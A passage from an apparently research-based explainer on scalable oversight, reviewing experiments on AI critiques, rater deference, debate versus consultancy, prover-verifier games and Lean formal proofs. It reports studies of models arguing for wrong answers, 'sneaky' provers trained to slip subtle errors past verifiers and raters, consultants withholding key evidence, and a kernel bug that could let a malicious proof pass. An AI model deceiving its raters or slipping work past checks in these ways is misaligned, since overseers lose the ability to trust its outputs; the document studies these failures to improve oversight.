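People using the model clearly did better than people or the model alone, but each column covers only four people. The experiment excluded the best unaided performer on each task because it was meant for people who knew less than the model. Those two scored 84% and 89% without help, above the average for people who used the model.

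Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggested that people may have done well on the exams by answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. That is weak evidence for this explanation, because hard questions could also lead to longer conversations.

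Simple arithmetic supports their suggestion, though. Someone who knows 42.9% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score 57.2%. If that person replaces every guess with the model's answer, the score becomes

42.9% + 57.1% × 57.2% = 75.6%

This nearly matches the 75.4% that people scored with the model. The calculation assumes that people recognise what they know, and that the model does equally well on what they don't. The same strategy would give only 72% on the stories, so participants there must have done something more. They reported asking the model for quotations and finding them in the text, which gave them a claim they could check.

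A rater who accepts the model's answers when unsure adds less to the model's score as models improve. If the model were right 95% of the time, a rater who knew 42.9% of the answers would add only about two percentage points.

### When people defer to the wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues' own experiments used questions that few participants could answer from what they already knew. In the first experiment, people who questioned GPT-3.5 were less accurate than the model alone. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected its answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right.

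Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This setup is similar to debate, in which two models argue before a judge, but simpler. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve participants' overall accuracy (73% against 69%), but it made them more accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

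In an experiment with GPT-4, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it and 75% for GPT-4 itself. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead research in a useful direction. The freelancers with the list also still had to find the flaw themselves, so the experiment was not a good test of critiques that name one.

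The experiment is better evidence about whether people defer to AI answers. Researching the questions made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, even though they earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people noticed whatever supported the answer they had already seen. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. This group is too small to show that people do as well without AI, but GPT-4's answers didn't obviously help the main participants.

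*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. According to Recchia and colleagues, the losses occurred in tasks where people made decisions, while people creating content with AI tended to gain. When people were better than the AI, the combination usually beat either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. In the face-matching studies reviewed by *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people with AI advice were never more accurate than the AI alone.

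That pattern is discouraging for raters, since they make decisions and increasingly work with critics that outperform them. But it doesn't contradict the gains Saunders and colleagues found, because they compared raters with critiques to raters without them. A critique can make raters much better and still leave them worse than the critic alone. Many of the 106 experiments also used older kinds of AI, and the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear gain or loss overall.

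A lack of feedback may explain some of the failures. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same research and found that AI explanations were associated with gains when people learned whether their decisions had been right, and with losses when they did not. This compares different experiments, so other differences between them could be responsible. Bowman's participants saw the correct answer after every question, yet their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average from the first half of their work to the second.

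### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes helping raters with AI critiques, but warns that raters given a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested which kinds of help lead raters to defer in this way in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Raters then judged the 280 sentences it was least confident about, and different groups saw different parts of its work.

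Without help, raters were right on 71% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly and 62% of those it had misjudged. When they saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% on the sentences it had judged correctly but fell significantly on those it had misjudged. When they saw only search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, their accuracy rose to 79% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong.

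Jain and colleagues then used the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62%, and a majority vote of raters who saw quotations for the rest. This produced the right verdict on 91.3% of the sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters without help. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, so they may have slightly overstated the gain.

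Once raters had more practice, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy. Seeing all of the AI's work, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) draws on 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception and recognising unsafe plans by AI agents. In one form of help, raters saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, with a reason for each. In another, Gemini split the question into parts and answered those it was confident about. The results below are for majority votes, usually among three raters.

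| Raters' accuracy | With Sonnet's possible answers | With Gemini's partial answers |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All questions, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions the AI got wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Questions the AI got wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because raters did better on questions the AI got right but corrected far fewer of its mistakes. Raters failed to recognise the danger in detailed unsafe plans in 10% of cases without help, 19% with Sonnet's answers and 15% with Gemini's.

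On a test of spotting lies, when Sonnet preferred a wrong answer and another listed answer was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Random guessing would have picked it at least a third of the time. Raters did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't just deferring to its verdict. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer were probably more convincing than its reasons for the right one.

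Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign raters to the different kinds of help, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the results. They also did not test critiques of a finished answer. Their results still show why developers need to measure raters' accuracy separately on questions the AI gets wrong.

### Errors the critic doesn't mention

Critiques can also fail because the critic makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. A model that misunderstands a question when answering it may misunderstand it again when criticising the answer. Its criticisms could all be accurate, yet it could still miss the error that matters. Using a different model helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes, and models' mistakes often overlap.

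A critic can also fail to explain a flaw that it has detected. Saunders and colleagues asked models to judge whether an answer contained a flaw and, separately, to describe one. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. But the researchers found no clear sign that models' ability to describe flaws was catching up with their ability to tell that an answer was flawed.

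Raters may also read less carefully when a critic finds nothing. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and the critic flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Only about 5% of the unflagged answers are wrong. If the low-prevalence effect applies to written work, raters will miss a larger share of the errors in these answers than they would without a critic.

Newer AI code reviewers also miss errors, but the October 2026 tests measured them without human reviewers, so the results don't show how many of the missed flaws a person working with the AI would catch. Programmers adopt only a small share of AI suggestions, but the share they reject can't be treated as a false-alarm rate, because they may reject a correct suggestion as unimportant.

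### What people add to a better critic

People can still improve the results of a critic that finds more errors than they do, by rejecting its false alarms. Suppose a critic reviews 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and flags 8 of the wrong answers and 18 of the right ones. A person then checks every flag, confirming 90% of the real errors and dismissing 70% of the false alarms. On average, these invented figures give:

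| | Critic alone | Critic and person |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 8 | 7.2 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 | 5.4 |

Having a person check the critic's flags means that 0.8 fewer errors are caught, but 12.6 fewer right answers are rejected. That is worthwhile unless missing an error is more than about 16 times as bad as rejecting a right answer. It may well be for dangerous commands or security flaws, and in those cases one person should not be able to dismiss the critic's warnings alone.

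People can raise the number of errors caught only by finding some that the critic missed. Raters without help can do this. In Shi and colleagues' data, they were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But raters were also wrong on 15.5% of questions that Sonnet got right. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and pairings of people with AI. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the two did better alone.

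Jain and colleagues had more success because their AI's confidence predicted fairly well when people would do better. But their method doesn't let raters correct the AI's confident mistakes. Their figures imply that the combined system still misjudged about 167 sentences, and that it never used raters' verdicts on roughly 125 of them because the AI had been confident.

People therefore still help when an AI critic is better than they are, mostly by rejecting false alarms and settling cases where the AI is unsure. They could also catch some of its confident mistakes if developers gave them a sample of the cases where it is confident and recorded their verdicts before showing them the AI's. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this, which their experiments did not include.

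## Does hearing two models argue help a person find the right answer?

A single AI critic can miss errors. Debate adds a second model that wins only if the first model's answer loses, so it has an incentive to keep looking for errors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way, in the hope that people could then judge answers too complicated for them to check directly.

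### How a debate works

Most of the experiments follow the same steps:

1. Researchers choose a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong.
2. They give each debater one answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
3. The debaters argue for their answers over several rounds and point out each other's errors.
4. A judge who knows less than the debaters chooses an answer.

Suppose two models are debating whether a character in a story dies. One quotes a line about the character's funeral, and the other quotes the next page, where the character walks in and interrupts it. A judge who has never read the story can tell from the second quotation that the character is alive.

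Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. The judge can question this consultant but doesn't hear from an opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, because the consultant deliberately defends wrong answers that a model trained for approval might defend unintentionally.

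The case for debate assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. That holds only if the honest debater can find the flaw and explain it in terms the judge can follow. The debaters must also be about equally skilled, since a much better arguer might win with either answer. The rules matter too, because a dishonest debater can use a vague term and decide what it meant only after hearing the reply. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues added cross-examination in *Writeup* partly for this reason.

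### Short arguments and full debates

The first experiments found no benefit. In their 90-second test on the QuALITY stories, Parrish and colleagues also showed judges arguments by hired writers for the right and wrong answers. Judges who saw the arguments did no better than those who saw only the story and the excerpts the writers had chosen. The writers had not replied to each other, so the researchers added counter-arguments in a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges with up to five minutes per judgement were right 74.8% of the time without any arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant.

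Judges in both experiments could search the story themselves, so the debaters had less to tell them. Michael's team did not let judges read the story. Its debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could show the judge short quotations, which software marked as genuine. The team also tested GPT-4 as a debater and consultant.

| Share of judgements that were right | Debate | Consultancy |
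|---|---|---|
| People arguing | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 arguing | 78% | 80% |

When people did the arguing, debates also finished sooner than consultancies, after an average of 2.7 rounds rather than 4.0. The ten-point gain in accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The researchers introduced consultancy and the AI debaters partway through the project, so the groups were not perfectly matched.

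In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and they kept the one that seemed most persuasive. Human judges who couldn't see the story were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters didn't change the judges' accuracy. Michael told Quanta Magazine that the models had become good enough at debating for results to start appearing.

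### When debaters become more persuasive

Khan's team also tested whether more persuasive models would mislead judges more often. To vary persuasiveness, they changed how many versions of an argument one model wrote before another picked the most persuasive. The team didn't tell either model which answer was right. They then rated 20 debaters in a tournament. When two copies of the same debater argued against each other, judges were right more often if that debater had a higher rating. In consultancy, judges were right less often as the consultant became more persuasive.

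The ratings help explain the difference. They use the Elo system, familiar from chess, and give each debater one rating for arguing right answers (R) and another for arguing wrong ones (W). When a debater faces its own copy,

chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((W − R)/400))

If the debater arguing for the right answer has an Elo rating 100 points higher than its opponent's, the judge should pick the right answer 64% of the time. A 200-point lead raises that to 76%. If better rhetoric raises both ratings equally, the judge's accuracy stays the same. Khan and colleagues found that ratings rose faster for debaters arguing for the right answer than for those arguing for the wrong one, so accuracy improved.

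In consultancy, general persuasiveness does not cancel out:

accuracy = 50% + (share of honest consultants believed − share of lying consultants believed) / 2

If half of consultants are honest and half are lying, a judge who believes 90% of the honest ones and 40% of the lying ones is right 75% of the time. If better rhetoric raises those shares to 98% and 70%, accuracy falls to 64%. If the judge believes every consultant, accuracy is 50%. In a debate, the judge can't believe both sides, so an argument that would persuade anyone on its own still has to beat a reply from an equally skilled opponent.

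This is good evidence that persuasive skill doesn't always harm judgement, but the judges in the tournament were AI models. People judged only GPT-4-Turbo's best-of-16 arguments. The closest evidence from human judges comes from Michael's experiment, where replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debates from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancies from 80% to 74%. That matches the trend among AI judges, but both changes could be due to chance. Khan and colleagues warn that their models were trained in ways that encourage honesty. A model with more practice at deception might close the gap between R and W.

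The human judges' mistakes in Michael's experiment show that an opponent can help by presenting evidence a dishonest consultant would hide. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant had held back key evidence. The most common problem in the debates they got wrong, found in 46% of them, was that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. More skilled debaters should make this mistake less often, while more skilled consultants would hide evidence better. Judges also ended a quarter of the debates they got wrong after a single round, before either side could reply.

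In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears both sides and the sides answer each other, so comparing the two methods can't separate the effects of these differences. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates them by also showing an AI judge two independent arguments without replies. Among the human experiments, Parrish's second comes closest to isolating the effect of replies, and it found no effect.

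### Judges who already have an opinion

People often have opinions to defend on public questions, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The participants judged specific claims about the disease before and after hearing GPT-4o argue from cited sources.

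| Judges' accuracy, before and after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| Everyone | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear for judges with mainstream views but not statistically significant for sceptics. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the consultant argued against it.

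*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers hid no text from the judges but told them not to look anything up. Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

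The debate group's initial accuracy was unusually low, and with only 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Two more groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other judges. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% after the debate, which is modest but clearly better than chance. Discussion then made people more confident without significantly improving their accuracy. Judges who began with a false belief about the general topic improved after debates, but they were still wrong more often than right.

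When asked directly about the same claims, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%, much better than people did. Someone who simply accepted either model's answer would have been right more often than the people who read a debate. But accepting the answer would not help if the model might be lying, which is the situation debate is meant for.

### Missing text and missing skill

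Debate helped people most in Khan's experiment, where the debaters could quote from a story that the judges didn't have. Because a short quotation can supply missing text but not the skill to follow a difficult proof, these results are better evidence of how debate helps judges who lack information than of how it helps judges who lack ability.

The quotations also had to be trustworthy. Khan and colleagues point out that without software to verify them, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story, and the judge could not tell. Carro's debates came closer to that situation. In one, a debater said the supersonic airliner Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976, while the other insisted that no reliable supersonic passenger aircraft existed. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had only the debaters' claims to go on. This may help explain why debate improved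 accuracy by about 10 points in Carro's experiments and 28 in Khan's, though the questions and models also differed.

Having exactly two options also makes the judge's task easier, because a judge who finds a fatal flaw in one answer knows that the other must be right. In ordinary work, both answers may be wrong, and winning a debate would then show only that one wrong answer was easier to defend.

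There is much less evidence about judges who lack skill. Recchia's non-specialists read arguments for both answers and showed no clear overall gain, but those arguments did not reply to each other. *Deception Chess* describes an informal game in which a player received advice from one honest and two dishonest advisers. That is closer to a real gap in skill, but a single game can't show how often people choose the right advice.

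Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. In a 50-step argument, for example, every step may look reasonable even though one is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step to attack. Saying "there must be a mistake somewhere" does not help the judge, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

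*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tested AI judges on code, logic and mathematics and found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. No published experiment appears to have tested full debates with human judges who had all the relevant material but lacked the skill to assess it, which is the position of many raters who check code or proofs.

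### What an opponent costs

Consultants in these experiments were wrong half the time, and most developers would consider a model with that error rate very bad. Splitting the consultancy results by whether the consultant was right shows how much the error rate affects them. The figures for Rahman's experiment combine the published results for judges who started out right and judges who started out wrong. The 88% for human consultants assumes they argued for right and wrong answers equally often.

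| Judges' accuracy | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people arguing | about 88% | 60% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 arguing | 74% | 87% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o arguing | 84% | 37% | 70% |

In 2023, GPT-4 was so bad at lying that judges were more accurate when it was wrong. In the other two cases, adding an opponent made judges less accurate when the consultant was right and much more accurate when the consultant was wrong. If judges behaved the same however often the consultant was wrong, debate would beat consultancy only when the consultant was wrong more than about 14% of the time in Michael's experiment, or about 30% in Rahman's. Judges would probably trust a more reliable consultant more, which would raise these thresholds.

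For approval training, the gap between how often judges accept right and wrong answers matters more. In Rahman's consultancies, judges accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a gap of 21 points. In debates, the right answer won 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%, a gap of 40 points. In Michael's experiment, where people did the arguing, the gap was about 48 points in consultancies and 68 in debates.

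The evidence from human judges therefore supports debate mainly when a skilled debater may be arguing for a wrong answer and the debaters can cite evidence that the judge can check. When a model is nearly always right, adding an opponent could make the judge's verdicts less accurate overall but still give the model a stronger incentive to be right during training.

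## Can models be trained to produce work that people can check?

Critiques and debates help raters check an answer that already exists. Developers can instead train the model to write answers that are easier to check. Researchers call an answer legible if a reader can follow it well enough to notice any mistake. The main experiment on legibility is OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which first showed how a model can become illegible without anyone rewarding it for impressing people.

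### Right answers that are hard to follow

Kirchner's team trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. A program rewarded the model when its final number matched the known answer, and no person or reward model judged its working. The model got many more answers right, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible.

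The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Half of the solutions were right and half were wrong. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from highly trained models as on solutions from less trained ones, and they took longer to judge the highly trained models' solutions correctly. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

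Raters can therefore lose accuracy even when a model isn't trained for approval. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which raters had much less trouble with a model trained for correctness. The difference may be in what was rewarded. Wen's team tested the whole program, which the raters also read. Kirchner's team rewarded only the final number, but the contractors read the steps leading to it, and the reward did little to keep those steps readable.

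The doubling counts both wrong solutions approved and right solutions rejected, so the false-approval rate may have risen by less. Someone who can't follow a solution may well reject it even if it is right. The researchers also counted a solution as right if its final number was right, but they asked contractors to judge the reasoning. A contractor who rejected a solution for bad reasoning would have been marked as mistaken if the final number was right.

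Developers now train reasoning models largely on whether their final answers are correct. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether such models' reasoning helps weaker models. Two small models read progressively longer portions of 84,396 reasoning records from 12 models and tried to finish each problem from there. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its reasoning was the second least helpful. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, had the most helpful reasoning, and across all 12 models, higher accuracy was only weakly associated with less helpful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39). The experiment had no human raters, and reasoning that helps a small model may still be tedious for a person to read.

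### The prover-verifier game

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model against a much weaker one that checked its work. The stronger model is the prover and the weaker one the verifier. Each round has the same steps:

1. The prover writes right and wrong solutions to problems with known answers.
2. The researchers train the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. They use essentially the same formula as for an ordinary reward model, but the known answer decides which solution wins.
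3. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that do.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again from fresh copies of both models.

A trick that fooled the verifier in one round becomes training data for the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another. If s is the amount by which the verifier's score exceeds the average for similar attempts at the same problem, the prover receives these rewards:

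| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with an above-average score | s | −s |
| Wrong, with an above-average score | −s | s |
| Any solution with an average or lower score | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, being convincing counts for more than being right. A helpful prover can lose more for a right but unconvincing solution than for a wrong one that scores slightly above average. The researchers also tried putting correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to find errors.

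One of OpenAI's examples shows how the sneaky solutions changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but gave 5 × 9 as 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. All the arithmetic in the third-round solution is right, so a reader has to compare it with the question to find the mistake.

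The researchers proved that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when two conditions can both hold: the helpful prover always gives correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover could write. The proof allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions, and it does not guarantee that training a real model will reach that outcome.

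### What legibility cost

Over successive rounds, the helpful prover got more answers right, and contractors judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, contractors judged its solutions about as well as they judged the original model's. OpenAI says the method improved correctness half as much as training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracy as 60% for the method and 80% for training for correct answers alone. Combined with OpenAI's claim, these figures would mean that the original model was right about 40% of the time.

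That is a high price if people only want to use the answers they approve. Suppose raters misjudge 10% of the legible model's solutions and 20% of the other model's, whether the solutions are right or wrong. For 100 answers from each model, those invented error rates give:

| | Trained only for correctness | Trained to be checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 60 |
| Right answers approved | 64 | 54 |
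| Wrong answers approved | 4 | 4 |

The less legible model gives users ten more right answers and no more undetected errors. The more legible model is better for training on raters' verdicts, because raters approve 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. That gap is 80 percentage points, compared with 60 for the less legible model.

The game also produces a model that is good at writing subtle errors. Kirchner and colleagues report that contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds, but they warn that the pilot behind this result may be flawed. Only ten contractors took part, with a minute per solution, and they saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could therefore explain the decline, or practice could have hidden some of the increase in difficulty. The finding about helpful solutions is more reliable because it comes from the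 main experiment, which assigned solutions to contractors at random.

Another version of the game rewarded the prover only for a high score from the verifier, as in ordinary approval training. The verifier generally became harder to exploit over successive rounds, but the contractors' accuracy did not improve significantly. This comparison also comes from the flawed pilot, so it is weak evidence that the separate roles are necessary.

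### A verifier of the right size

The game worked similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had one ten-thousandth. One prover, asked about Shawna's father, wrote a long passage about "useful notations", turned the ages into dollars and answered 385. Such a small verifier may be unable to detect some errors, which would leave the prover with no useful signal to learn from.

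When the verifier was as large as the prover, training failed in a different way. The verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the prover's answers were accurate but hard to follow. The researchers suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. They can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems. The human data for the large verifier again come from the pilot.

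Even the successful result is weak evidence about whether people could check work that is beyond their ability. Most adults could solve these school problems with enough time, so the contractors lacked time rather than skill. The method also needs problems with known answers. The researchers hope that legibility learned on such problems would carry over to others, but they could not check this because they tested only one collection of problems.

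### Solving first, explaining afterwards

Training a model to write checkable solutions may make it less correct because it has to work out its answer in the same text that it must make easy to read. Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, only to get answers right. They then trained a second, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answers. A sneaky translator, which was told the right answer, wrote convincing arguments for wrong ones.

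| Share of 1,024 test problems answered correctly | |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the rewriting barely reduced correctness. But the comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. In Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game, the prover had no space to reason before writing its solution, and they acknowledge that this may have caused much of its poor performance. They used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a model from 2023.

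Kim and Lee also did not run a test with people. Their examples became shorter and better organised, but neither quality guarantees that a rater will find a mistake. On the 43% of problems that the solver got wrong, the translator had to present a wrong answer clearly. Kim and Lee penalised the translator in training for making those answers too convincing. This should help, but an experiment would need to measure how many of the wrong answers raters accept. A translation can also hide how the solver reached its answer, because the translator has to preserve only the answer.

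### Proofs that a computer can check

Researchers have mainly used prover-verifier games to train models, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). The alternative is to run a fixed checker on each answer a model gives. In mathematics, a model can write a formal proof, and a computer can check that every step follows from the basic rules of logic.

Writing formal proofs used to take people years. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days.

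On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he had found with Claude, consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading it at one line a second would take more than six months without a break. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours to read at the same speed.

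Lean checked both versions, so nobody had to read either one to establish that the theorem was true. Lean has a relatively small core program, the kernel, that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Rubinstein compiled the whole proof and confirmed that its main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The kernel then accepted every file, and a second, independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on. The shorter version passed the same kinds of checks.

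A kernel is like the small verifier in the game, except that its rules are fixed and it needs no training. It could never have found the proof, but a more capable author is no more likely to get a false step past it unless the kernel has a bug. In July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that could have let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of anything. The second kernel did not have that bug, but a proof could have exploited a different bug in each kernel.

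The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers guarded against this. They ran several checkers, written in different programming languages, on an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not affect them. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

### What people still have to check

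A computer can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people must make sure that the statement means what they intended. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Someone could write this in Lean using its standard type for natural numbers without excluding zero. The file would compile, but the statement would be false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because Lean would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous. If the file covered only n = 4, a case Fermat proved, Lean would accept a valid proof, and a careless reader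 could mistake it for a proof of the whole theorem.

People had little to check for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where specialists had examined it carefully. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

Other statements are much harder to check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one paper, for example, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, but the Lean code proves only a corollary. Another company, Axiom, produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of basic algebraic structures. The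 theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When Buzzard wrote the Xena post, he had met no one who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

A proof can also be checked without being explained. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of AI models, but the guide relies on 13 intermediate claims that it does not prove outright. Mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". For someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, a Lean check is much more reliable than a hurried reader, but it doesn't show why the theorem is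 true.

### Which work allows a proof

Formal proofs can also show that a program is correct, if someone can state exactly what the program must do. Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what, according to Lean. Its engineers prove security properties of a model of the software, then test whether the working code behaves like the model. If the tests miss a difference between the two, the proof may not hold for the working code.

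The choice of theorem matters as much for programs as in mathematics. *log who watches the watchers* examines a version of zlib, a widely used data compression program, that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem does not cover how the program handles damaged or malicious files that it did not compress itself, or how much memory it uses. Unlike ordinary tests, which can pass wrong code, the proof covers every input below the size limit, but people still have to notice what the theorem leaves out.

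Most work raters judge has no such theorem. A computer can check the arithmetic in a drug dose, but whether the patient should take the drug depends on evidence about the patient and what the patient wants. A proof that a bridge will stand depends on measurements of the ground and assumptions about traffic. For a summary, a business plan or career advice, people can't write down in advance everything that would make the answer good.

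## Does help still work when the model is far stronger than its checker?

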